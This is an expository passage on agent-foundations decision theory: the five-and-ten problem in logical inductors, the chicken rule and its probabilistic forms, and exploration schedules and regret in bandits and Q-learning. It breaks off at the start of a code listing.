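*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how the five-and-ten problem can arise in a logical inductor, even though the inductor prices sentences by how well traders' bets turn out and doesn't need a proof to form a belief.

Garrabrant sets up a series of agents, one for each day *n*. The agent Aₙ outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is

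Uₙ = Aₙ / 10,

so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent uses that day's market prices to compare two conditional expectations. It outputs 5 if

E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10),

and otherwise it outputs 10. One would hope that the agents eventually always take the ten. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which they eventually always take the five.

In his construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. Every day this trader uses conditional contracts to keep the estimated expected utility of taking the five near 0.5, which is correct, and that of taking the ten near 0, which is wrong. The agent compares the two estimates and takes the five.

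Sam Eisenstat points out in a comment on the post that a trader can build a conditional contract from ordinary shares. Suppose the trader wants to offer a bet at 1 cent that the ten will pay 1, on condition that the agent takes it. The trader sells one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets 1" and buys a hundredth of a share of "the agent takes the ten". If the first sentence has a hundredth of the price of the second, the sale pays for the purchase. The result depends on what happens next:

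| | Trader's result |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the five | $0.00 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets 1 | −$0.99 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets nothing | +$0.01 |

The trader would lose 99 cents per contract if the agent took the ten. But when the market's estimate is 0.01 for the ten and 0.5 for the five, the agent takes the five. Both shares then become worthless, and the trader neither loses nor gains. The next day it can repeat the trade with all its wealth. Its contracts on the five don't lose money either, because their price is accurate.

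Better-informed traders can buy contracts on the ten for 1 cent, but these contracts also lapse, so the buyers never grow rich enough to move the price. In most markets, a trader who keeps a price wrong loses money to those who know better, but here the wrong price stops the agent from taking the ten, and the trader loses money only if the agent takes it.

The construction needs the market to learn each day's choice and payoff before the next round, so that the trader can bet again. Garrabrant says the construction still works on a subset of the days if the results arrive more slowly.

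### Whether the rich trader can really hold the price

Garrabrant claims only that some logical inductor behaves this way. When another commenter, William_S, asks whether a very rich trader is representative of the problem, Eisenstat replies that the behavior of logical inductors is hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects problems found this way to correspond to real ones in highly capable agents, but calls this a difficult question.

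Eisenstat also points out a solution to this particular example. Suppose the market gives probability 1 to every proved sentence and its prices are *propositionally consistent*, meaning that they follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is easy to prove that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 1, so the market must give probability zero to "the agent takes the ten and doesn't get 1". As long as taking the ten has positive probability, the agent's expected utility given that it does so is exactly 1, and no trader can push it lower.

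A later objection is that the construction fails even without these changes. The standard algorithm for building a logical inductor limits each trader's bets by how much the trader could lose in any world consistent with the theorems the deductive process has published so far. A published theorem is true in all of these worlds, so a trader that buys shares of it for less than $1 can't lose by this measure, and the algorithm doesn't limit how many shares the trader buys.

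Suppose the deductive process publishes the theorem that the agent gets 1 if it takes the ten. A trader with almost no money can now bet on it with as many shares as it has time to name, a number that grows extremely fast from day to day. The rich trader has a large but limited budget, so it can't stop these bets from moving the price. The market comes to expect the right payoff, and the agent takes the ten.

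Capping each trader's purchases according to its wealth would close this loophole. A market with the cap isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it by making bets that grow very fast, but it seems to keep the useful properties that logical inductors are known to have. Whether a rich trader can keep a price false despite a published theorem therefore depends on the details of how the market limits bets.

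These objections apply only when the market can learn by proof, in time, what taking the ten would pay. Eisenstat explains that the five-and-ten problem was meant as an illustration. The aim was to handle decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove the payoffs and has to generalize from experience. In those cases the small trader has no theorem to bet on.

Strong evidence that falls short of proof may not prevent the false belief. Suppose a slow program determines the payoff of the ten, and the market assigns 99 percent probability to a payoff of 1, based on many similar programs. Suppose it also assigns 1 percent probability to the agent taking the ten. The rich trader can arrange the prices so that this 1 percent falls entirely within the 1 percent of cases where the payoff is zero. The market's expected payoff for the ten, given that the agent takes it, is then zero, despite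 the 99 percent probability that the program's answer is 1. These prices are consistent with one another, and if the agent takes the five, all bets on the ten's payoff given that the agent takes it are called off.

Unlimited bets on theorems defeat the rich trader, but they might also let spurious proofs affect the market's prices. With such bets, whatever the system proves about an action soon determines the price the agent uses. The argument from Löb's theorem depends on this kind of link between proving a sentence and acting on it. The same danger arises in the decision problem called Troll Bridge.

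### Where each agent loses the evidence

The three agents differ in what keeps a low rating in place.

| | Greedy learner | Proof-based agent | Market-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why nothing corrects the low rating | The agent receives no rewards from the action | A valid proof supports the rating | Bets on the action lapse |
| Status of the belief | False and untested | True because the agent avoids the action | A bad forecast that is never tested |
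| Effect of more thinking | None, unless the agent knows how the rewards are related | Lets the agent find the spurious proof | Helps if it proves the payoff in time |

The greedy learner has a false belief about an arm's average reward. That average is the same whether or not the agent pulls the arm, and a few more pulls would usually reveal the error. The proof-based agent's belief, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", is about its own action as well as the payoff. It is true only because the agent takes the five. If the agent took the ten, it would get 10, and the belief would be false.

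In the market, a share of the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is worth $1 whenever the agent takes the five, so the prices of such sentences would mislead an agent in the same way as the spurious proof. Garrabrant's agent instead uses conditional expectations, which don't treat a claim as true just because its condition is false. But bets conditional on taking the ten are called off when the agent takes the five, so, like the greedy learner, it gets no evidence about the ten.

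Making the agents less certain doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof conditional on facing it. For the market, William_S suggests funding traders to keep every action at or above some small probability when the agent decides. Eisenstat replies that this wouldn't cost the rich trader anything, because its contracts lapse if the agent doesn't take the ten, whatever the market's probability for that action was. The trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten sometimes.

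## How much exploration a value learner needs

The simplest protection against lock-in is to make the agent ignore its estimates now and then. An *ε-greedy* agent repeats four steps on every round:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below ε, it picks one of the available actions uniformly at random. This is an *exploration step*.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest current value.
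4. It uses the reward to update the value of the action it took.

An exploration step can also select the action the agent already prefers. With |A| actions, the agent therefore takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and each of the others with probability ε/|A| (*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). With two actions and ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 0.975 and 0.025.

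In the bandit where arm A always gives 0.5 and arm B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, an agent that prefers B loses 0.1 on average each time it explores A. If it explores A in 2.5% of rounds, it loses an average of 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025 a round, or about 25 over 10,000 rounds.

Early mistakes also add to the loss, because the agent still switches to A whenever B's failures outnumber its wins. It then pulls B only once in 40 rounds on average. B's wins take an average of five more pulls to match its failures again, so each lapse lasts about 200 rounds. The agent has two lapses on average, which together add about 39 to the loss. This brings the expected loss over 10,000 rounds to about 63, compared with nearly 667 for a greedy agent.

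A larger ε shortens the lapses, but the agent permanently loses more reward to random pulls of A. With ε = 0.5, a lapse lasts only 20 rounds, but the random pulls reduce total reward by about 250 over the 10,000 rounds. The best constant ε for this bandit is about 0.06 over 10,000 rounds and about 0.006 over a million. An agent that will run for a long time should therefore explore less as it goes on.

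### What Q-learning needs to find the right values

For problems with several states, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that each value Q(s, a) converges with probability 1 to the true value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. They assumed that rewards are bounded and that the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair.

The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. When outcomes are random, any finite number of trials can give misleading results, and Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition.

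The remaining condition is that the step sizes α for each state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced this pair of requirements in 1951. A step size of 1/n on the n-th trial of an action meets both, and in a bandit it makes each action's estimated value the plain average of its rewards.

The infinite sum lets the agent overcome any wrong starting value. Suppose arm B starts at zero and the step size on the n-th pull is 1/(n + 1)². The starting value then keeps a weight of

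(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × ... = 1/2,

however often the agent pulls B. Even if every pull won, B's value could not rise above 0.5, so unlimited exploration would not help.

Because the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the effect of random noise dies out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate of B's value would keep fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. It would repeatedly fall below 0.5, and each time the agent would switch to the worse arm.

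Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one experience. The newest card is on top, and a card with the starting values is at the bottom. To take an action, a player goes down the deck to the first card for that state and action and flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card, moves to the next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another matching card.

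The agent's current Q-values equal the best expected scores in this game. As the deck grows, the game resembles the real environment more closely, so the game's values approach the real ones. If the agent stops trying an action, the deck holds only a limited number of cards for that action. A player can still reach the bottom card, so the starting value influences the estimate forever.

The theorem covers the agent's estimates but not its behavior. An agent that acted at random forever would learn the correct values but keep earning poor rewards. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) defines a class of rules that avoid this. A rule is *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration* (GLIE) if the agent takes every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often, and if its choices become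 greedy in the limit. A Q-learner that follows such a rule converges to the correct values and an optimal policy.

A constant ε is not GLIE, because the agent never becomes greedy. Stopping exploration after a fixed number of rounds is not GLIE either, because the agent then explores only finitely often. Singh and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out mistakes it can't undo.

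### How quickly exploration can fade

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory, show whether a fading ε still gives infinitely many trials. Let p(t) be the probability that the agent makes an exploratory pull of arm B on round t.

If the probabilities p(t) have a finite sum, then with probability 1 the agent makes only finitely many such pulls. The expected number of such pulls after round T is the sum of p(t) over t > T, which shrinks to zero as T grows.

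If the probabilities p(t) add up to infinity and the rounds are independent, the agent makes infinitely many such pulls with probability 1. The chance of no such pull from round T onward is the product of 1 − p(t) over all t ≥ T, which is at most exp(−[p(T) + p(T+1) + ...]). This bound is zero because the sum is infinite.

With two arms, p(t) is half of ε on that round. The expected numbers of exploratory pulls of B are as follows:

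| ε on round t | In 10,000 rounds | In 1,000,000 rounds | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 250 | 25,000 | Infinite |
| 1/t | 4.9 | 7.2 | Infinite |
| 1/t² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With ε = 1/t², about 36 percent of agents never make an exploratory pull of B, so many would stay locked in. With ε = 1/t, every agent eventually makes as many as it needs, but this may take a very long time. The expected number of exploratory pulls of B rises by one each time the round number grows about 7.4-fold, so an agent at round 10,000 makes one more, on average, by about round 74,000. An agent whose record for B is one failure behind needs five such pulls on average.

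When there are several states, each state needs its own schedule. In the earlier example with two doors, the best route was the right door followed by the second lever, and the agent's values favored the other option both times. Suppose that in game t the agent explores with probability 1/t at the doors and again at the levers, each time choosing between the two options with equal probability. It then takes the best route with probability 1/(4t²). Over all games, these probabilities add up to only about 0.4, so the agent will most likely never try the best route.

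Singh and colleagues avoid this by setting ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the agent's visits to state s and c is between 0 and 1. Exploration in the room with the levers then decreases only when the agent enters it, and the agent tries the second lever infinitely often. The number of visits depends on earlier random choices, so the trials are no longer independent and the proof uses an extended version of the second lemma, which sums the probability of each trial given everything that happened before it.

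### How much reward each rule loses

A GLIE agent can still lose a lot of reward before its value estimates are accurate, so researchers also compare exploration rules by their regret. With a constant ε, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the agent never stops taking bad actions at random.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a fading ε can reduce this to logarithmic growth. Their schedule for K arms is

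ε = cK / (d²n) on round n, or 1 if this is larger,

where d is no greater than the difference in average reward between the best arm and the second best, and c is a constant that should be above about 5.

In the example with arms A and B, K is 2 and d is 0.1. With c = 5, ε is 1,000/n, so the agent acts completely at random for the first 1,000 rounds. It loses about 165 to exploration over 10,000 rounds, more than the total loss of 63 with a constant ε of 0.05. The two losses are about equal after 100,000 rounds. After a million, the agent has lost about 400 with the fading schedule, compared with about 2,500 with the constant ε. Singh and colleagues' schedule also fades like 1/n, but it starts more than a thousand times lower, which is enough for eventual convergence but can leave early mistakes in place for a very long time.

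The fading schedule requires the designer to know roughly how much the arms' average rewards differ. Auer and colleagues tested it on seven problems with two or ten arms, for 100,000 rounds each. It nearly always did best when they tuned c for the problem, but its performance fell quickly when c was wrong, and no single value worked well on all seven. It also wasted pulls when there were several bad arms of different quality, because it explored the worst as often as the second best.

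Auer and colleagues also analyzed UCB1, a version of the upper confidence bound method that uses no randomness. After trying each arm once, the agent always pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / m),

where n is the number of rounds so far and m is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. When the agent neglects an arm, m stays the same while ln n keeps growing. The bonus eventually becomes large enough for the agent to pull the arm again, so lock-in can't last.

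For two arms whose averages differ by Δ, the regret of UCB1 is at most 8 ln n / Δ plus a small constant. In the example, this bound is about 737 after 10,000 rounds, more than the greedy agent actually loses, so it is no use for short runs. After a million rounds the bound is about 1,105, while the greedy agent loses nearly 67,000. Auer and colleagues also tested a refined version of UCB1, for which they could not prove a bound. It mostly matched a well-tuned fading ε without needing to know Δ. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule that works across such problems can do better than logarithmic growth in regret.

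In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one number from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose the agent knows that A is worth 0.5 and at first considers every average from 0 to 1 equally likely for B. If B fails on its first pull, the agent still pulls B on the next round with probability 0.25. After 3 wins in 10 pulls the probability is 0.11, and after 12 wins in 40 it is below 0.01. The agent thus explores an arm in proportion to the chance that the arm is better, without a separate rule to force exploration. Researchers proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling's regret also grows logarithmically in standard bandits.

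| Rule | Growth of regret | Forced random actions | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ε | Proportional to time | Yes | ε |
| Fading ε | Logarithmic if well tuned | Yes | A lower limit on the difference between arms |
| UCB1 | Logarithmic | No | The range of the rewards |
| Thompson sampling | Logarithmic | No, but its choices are random | Initial beliefs about the arms |

### Values that include the agent's own exploration

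An agent that explores will sometimes take bad actions in the future, and its estimates may or may not take this into account. Q-learning leaves it out. Its update uses the highest value in the next state, as if the agent were going to act greedily from then on. *SARSA*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the value of the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next:

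Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

If *a′* is an exploratory action with a terrible result, SARSA lowers the value of the preceding action. It therefore estimates how good an action is for an agent that will keep exploring. For an agent that never explores, the two updates are identical.

Cliff walking is the standard example. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path has 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff, while a path along the top row has 17.

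With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, an agent walking along the edge accidentally steps toward the cliff with probability 0.025 at each square. It passes ten such squares, so it falls on about 22 percent of its attempts. A Q-learner correctly learns that the edge is the best path for an agent that never moves at random, so it walks there and sometimes falls. A SARSA agent learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. In the published results, SARSA scores roughly −25 a game during learning and Q-learning roughly −50.

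Neither agent has a false belief, because their values estimate different quantities. But an accurate SARSA value can become false when the agent stops exploring. If the designer abruptly sets ε to zero, the edge is safe and a path along it would score −13. The agent still rates the edge low because of its earlier falls, so it stays on the longer path permanently.

Reducing ε gradually avoids this. Singh and colleagues proved that SARSA with a GLIE rule converges to the optimal values and an optimal policy. They also studied agents that never stop exploring and choose each action with a fixed probability based on its rank, for which SARSA converges to the best policy possible at those exploration rates. The best action can depend on the exploration rate. In one small example, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9 when the agent doesn't explore, but 58.6 and 58.8 when half its actions are exploratory.

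### Large problems and distant rewards

A robot that sees through a camera can't keep a table of values, because it almost never sees the same image twice. It needs *function approximation*, in which a formula or a neural network computes the values from a limited set of parameters. Evidence about one action then also changes the estimated values of others, sometimes making them less accurate. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

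Recent theory gives a weaker guarantee for the linear case, in which each value is a weighted sum of features. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025), building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, proves that the weights approach a bounded set and gives a rate of convergence to it. Many researchers had believed that the weights could grow without limit. The agent in the proof acts at random with probability ε and otherwise favors actions with higher values. It may still prefer the wrong action, because a bounded set can contain wrong estimates.

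Even with a good approximation, ε-greedy may take far too long to reach an important state. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how this depends on the problem. In one of its examples, an agent has 13 steps to cross a grid and gets a reward only at the goal, so every step has to be right. If there are four moves, ε is 0.1, and the agent's values favor a wrong move at every step, it makes all 13 right moves in one game with probability 0.025¹³, or about once in 7 × 10²⁰ games.

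Small rewards along the way can make the same task easy. If there is one every two steps, an agent that has reached the last reward it knows has to find only two new moves, which it does with probability 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. But if the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow them there and then needs exponentially many games to discover the goal.

Dann and colleagues measure this with the *myopic exploration gap*. The gap is large when the agent could do much better with a policy that its random actions often sample, and small when the better policy is far from its current behavior. They prove that the number of games the agent plays with a poor policy is at most roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of this gap, and that no analysis can improve much on this bound for ε-greedy. Their proof assumes that the approximation can represent the true values.

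The gap is largest when actions don't affect the next state. In that case, with a well-chosen ε, regret over T games grows at most like T to the power of 2/3. In the worst case with 13 steps, the bound from Dann and colleagues grows like T to the power of 14/15. The average loss per game still goes to zero, but so slowly that the guarantee has little practical value. Dann and colleagues point out that designers use ε-greedy anyway because it is easy to implement and works well on many practical problems, while methods with better worst-case guarantees often need too much computation to use with large neural networks.

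Raising ε doesn't reliably help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a neural network that used Q-learning to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Values of ε from 0.2 to 0.5 gave almost the same learning curves, and the researchers concluded that uniformly random actions did not improve exploration effectively. This was a single task, but there may be a general reason. When success takes a long sequence of actions, more random actions make the agent more likely to find the next right move but also more likely to leave a good path it has already found.

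The same problem appears in the training of language models. *POPE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems it almost never solved, and encouraged it to vary its choice of each *token*, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. Early in training, the model's output rapidly became more random, and it stayed that way. A correct solution needs many suitable tokens in a row, so random changes to single tokens rarely produce one.

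Better methods direct the agent toward what it doesn't know. A common test is DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at a time and finds the large reward only if it goes right on every step. With 50 rows, an agent that chooses left or right at random succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ games. *EUBRL* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for reaching parts of the environment where its model is uncertain, and reports solving DeepSea in fewer steps than the methods it was compared with. Because the bonus is included in the value updates, an unexplored state many steps away can raise the value of the first step toward it and so lead the agent there.

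*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that an agent trained on such bonuses has to keep relearning where to go, because the bonus for a state shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with it. The paper proposes a tree search guided by uncertainty instead, and says that systematic exploration is still poorly understood when rewards are rare.

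## The chicken rule and its probabilistic forms

An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong because it may prove that it won't take the ten, and then any claim about what the ten would pay follows. The *chicken rule* prevents this. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it must take that action at once. It checks for such proofs before it compares any payoffs:

```
Agent A():
    for each action a:
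        if "A() ≠ a" is provable: return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u for which "A() = a → U() = u" is provable
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

"Provable" again means provable in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, which the agent checks with a halting oracle.

Vladimir Slepnev published an agent of this kind in 2011, and Benson-Tilsen credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov. The rule became known as "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares it to the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The proof uses a program that looks up the forecast about itself and does the opposite, as the agent does with forecasts of its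 own action.

### Why the spurious proof disappears

Suppose the formal system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" from the universe's code alone.
2. Suppose it also proved the spurious sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0".
3. The payoff can't be both 10 and 0, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten.
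4. In its opening check, the agent would therefore find a proof that it won't take some action, and it would take that action.
5. The system would have proved something false, which a sound system never does.

The same reasoning rules out a wrong payoff for the five. The agent finds only the correct payoffs, 5 and 10, and takes the ten. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem no longer works, because it relied on the agent taking the five after proving the spurious sentence.

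A sound agent never triggers the chicken rule, because it never proves that it won't take an action. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent can't prove that its own system is consistent, let alone sound, so it can't rule out either action. An observer who reasons from the stronger axioms of standard set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, and therefore that the agent takes the ten.

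The rule prevents the agent from proving which action it will take, but the agent can still prove the consequences of each action. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own program, the agent proves from the code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so it takes one.

### A version without an oracle

Real programs have no halting oracle, but Vladimir_Nesov shows that a limited proof search can give the same protection if the programmer knows how long the useful proofs are.

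Suppose the agent examines proofs in order of length, and the proofs that each bill pays its face value have at most 1,000 symbols. If a spurious proof about the ten were just as short, the agent could combine it with the correct proof about the ten to prove, in a little over 2,000 symbols, that it won't take the ten. The programmer therefore makes the agent first search all proofs of up to, say, 2,100 symbols for one about its own action. The agent then compares payoffs, using proofs of up to 1,000 symbols.

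As long as the proof system is consistent, the agent will never find a proof that it won't take the ten. If it found one, it would take the ten, and the system could prove this by tracing the program's execution. The system would then prove both that the agent takes the ten and that it doesn't.

The protection takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of the proofs roughly squares the number of candidates. A commenter, endoself, points out that the length of the search is part of the agent's code, so a longer search might make the useful proofs longer too. Nesov accepts that this could happen and says that the programmer needs a limit on the length of the useful proofs that still holds after extending the search. Such a limit is easy to find in the five-and-ten problem, because the useful proofs never mention the agent's code.

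### Agents that follow the rule without stating it

Slepnev later found that the agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule if it has a halting oracle or if the problem is set in *modal logic*, here a logic of statements about what is provable. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), describes such an agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome" and takes the action from the sentence with the best outcome.

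Suppose the list of possible payoffs goes up to a million dollars. If it were provable that the agent won't take the ten, it would also be provable that "if I take the ten, I get a million", which would give the agent a reason to take the ten, just as the chicken rule would. *Musings on Exploration* therefore describes proof-based agents as having an implicit exploration step. If 10 is the highest payoff on the list, the agent may be able to prove that it takes the ten, and therefore that the five "would" pay 10. This is harmless because the agent already gets the best possible payoff.

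Benson-Tilsen reached a similar result for his agents that check possible payoffs in a fixed order. Starting every search at the highest possible payoff has the effect of the chicken rule, because an action that the agent provably won't take gets the highest rating. He proves that no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the actions' true payoffs are. The method resembles giving a reinforcement learner optimistic starting values so that it tries every action, but here a sound agent never has to take the action to correct the inflated rating.

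In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Slepnev suggests that the problem of false beliefs about untaken actions may come from approximating an ideal reasoner rather than from the ideal itself. Eisenstat replies that generalizing from experience seems to be a different kind of problem, one that will need new ideas.

Benson-Tilsen is himself uneasy about the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thinks it might, even though the case the rule covers never arises, because the agent could see that without the rule it would lose the ability to reason about its alternatives.

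Some forecasts of an agent's choice rest on evidence rather than proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, so a brain scan reveals which bill it is about to take. The scan is strong evidence but not a proof, so the rule stated above wouldn't apply to it. An agent whose beliefs rest on such evidence needs a rule about probabilities.

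### From a proof to a random draw

Demski sets out four forms of the rule in *Troll Bridge*, each a small step from the one before:

| Form | The agent takes an action it doesn't prefer when | What the form secures |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | It proves that it won't take the action | A consistent model in which it takes the action |
| Probability zero | It gives the action probability zero | A defined conditional expectation |
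| ε-chicken | It gives the action a probability below ε | Actual experience of the action |
| ε-exploration | A random draw tells it to, with probability ε | Actual experience of the action |

A *model* of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which they all hold. If the axioms don't prove a sentence, they have a model in which it is false. The proof form therefore guarantees that for each action there is a model in which the agent takes it, and the agent can reason about what happens there. In the models where the agent takes an action it actually rejects, it does so because of the chicken rule. The Troll Bridge problem relies on this.

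The second form replaces provability with the agent's own probabilities, so the agent takes an action if it assigns that action probability zero. An agent that follows evidential decision theory needs this rule because it can't condition on an action of probability zero. If the agent gives probability zero to everything it can disprove and a positive probability to everything else, the two forms are equivalent. The rule then never forces an action as long as the agent's logic is sound.

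A positive probability may still be too small to be useful. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by the probability of an action magnifies any error in the estimate being divided. Suppose the agent estimates the payoff of the ten multiplied by the probability of taking it, and this estimate is off by one cent. If the agent takes the ten half the time, its payoff estimate is off by two cents. If it takes the ten once in 1,000 rounds, its payoff estimate is off by $10, the full value of the bill.

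ε-chicken deals with this by treating a very unlikely action like an impossible one. Consider again the agent that takes the ten with probability 1 in 1,000, where nine-tenths of that probability belongs to malfunctions that destroy the bill. The zero-probability rule does nothing here, and the agent values the ten at $1. With ε = 0.05, the agent must take the ten, because 0.001 is below 0.05. If a working agent takes it often enough to bring the total to 5 percent of rounds, and malfunctions are no more common than before, the expected payoff of the ten rises to about $9.80. The agent then prefers the ten.

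This step also means that forced exploration actually happens. An agent that can learn its own habits will notice that it never takes some action, lower the action's probability below ε, and then have to take it. It can't settle into a regular schedule either. Suppose it took the ten on every twentieth round and noticed the pattern. On the twentieth round it would be nearly certain of taking the ten, so the probability of the five would fall below ε and the rule would make it take the five. The same would happen with any pattern the agent can detect, so the exploration steps look random to the agent.

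ε-exploration gets its randomness from outside, for example from a random number generator. The agent doesn't have to consult its beliefs about its own action, which is why an ordinary reinforcement learner can use this form. The proof form does nothing for such a learner, since it doesn't reason about its own code, and a random draw is not enough by itself to stop a logical reasoner from proving what it will do on the other rounds. Some of the exploring agents that Demski considers therefore use both a random draw and the zero-probability rule.

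Results about the chicken rule need not carry over to exploration, because high probability doesn't behave exactly like proof. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced by "at least 95 percent probable". One reason is that a conclusion can be less probable than each of the premises it follows from. If P and "if P, then Q" are both provable, so is Q, but if each has a probability of 95 percent, the probability of Q may be as low as 90 percent.

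### Judging consequences by the length of their proofs

In the simple five-and-ten problem, the genuine proof about the ten is shorter than the spurious one, which suggests judging such claims by the length of their proofs. Garrabrant conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B really would follow if A were true. Demski describes these *proof-length counterfactuals* as essentially a generalization of chicken rules. The chicken rule ensures that the agent has no proof that an action won't happen, whereas under the conjecture such a proof is acceptable if it is long enough.

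Eisenstat found a case where the idea fails, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. A safe action pays 5. A risky action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the risky action if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that this pays 10, and otherwise it takes the safe one. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the risky action should pay 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

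1. Suppose the agent takes the risky action and doesn't get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent takes the risky action only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves that the action pays 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can check that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes the risky action. It therefore proves everything supposed in step 1.
4. Adding the supposition to Peano arithmetic thus creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
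5. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so Peano arithmetic refutes the supposition. If the agent takes the risky action, it gets 0.

Peano arithmetic has no proof that the risky action pays 10, so by the conjecture the agent would get 0. Eisenstat blames step 2, which reasons backward from the action to its cause. Counterfactual reasoning normally keeps the causes of an action fixed and follows only its effects. He also describes a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to some length *n*. Both claims then have proofs, but the proof of the wrong one is far shorter, and its length grows only logarithmically with *n*.

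*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the conjecture by adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic to the axioms. With this axiom, the proof that the risky action yields 10 takes only a few lines, while the proof that it yields 0 has to use Gödel's theorem. The new version gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example, but he found a counterexample to it too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, which required a more general notion of probability.

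### The objection that exploration is a hack

A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* argues that good decisions shouldn't depend on an agent sometimes acting against its own judgment. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, since it may still find a good argument for any of its options. The commenter would prefer a theory that relies only on this natural uncertainty.

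Another commenter asks why, in that case, almost every bandit algorithm explores. The reply is that a bandit has many rounds, so the agent can accept a poor reward now to gain information it can use later. In a one-time decision, the agent has no later round in which to use what it learns, so exploration serves only to make its estimates well defined. The post's author agrees that exploration is a hack but is willing to rely on it while studying other parts of the problem.

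The complaint about wasted rewards applies only to ε-chicken and ε-exploration, since a sound agent never acts on the other two forms. Even for a single decision, exploration can be useful if the agent learns from trials by others. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* says that an agent built on a logical inductor learns mostly from similar but simpler agents. An agent with a very large brain can simulate one with a somewhat smaller brain in the same problem and see what happened when that agent explored. Later agents can therefore learn what taking the ten yields, even if each agent faces the five-and-ten problem only once. The post's author replies that this doesn't reduce the amount of exploration, because the usual design still requires infinitely many exploration steps over the whole series of agents. An agent that explores on its only decision may still end up with the five.

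## Exploration in a logical inductor: the algorithm and what it guarantees

An agent that uses a logical inductor has a price for every sentence about its own choice, so it can follow the ε-chicken rule without an outside source of randomness. Garrabrant describes such an agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. It faces one five-and-ten problem a day, in which the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. On day *n* it runs this program:

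```
Agent Aₙ:
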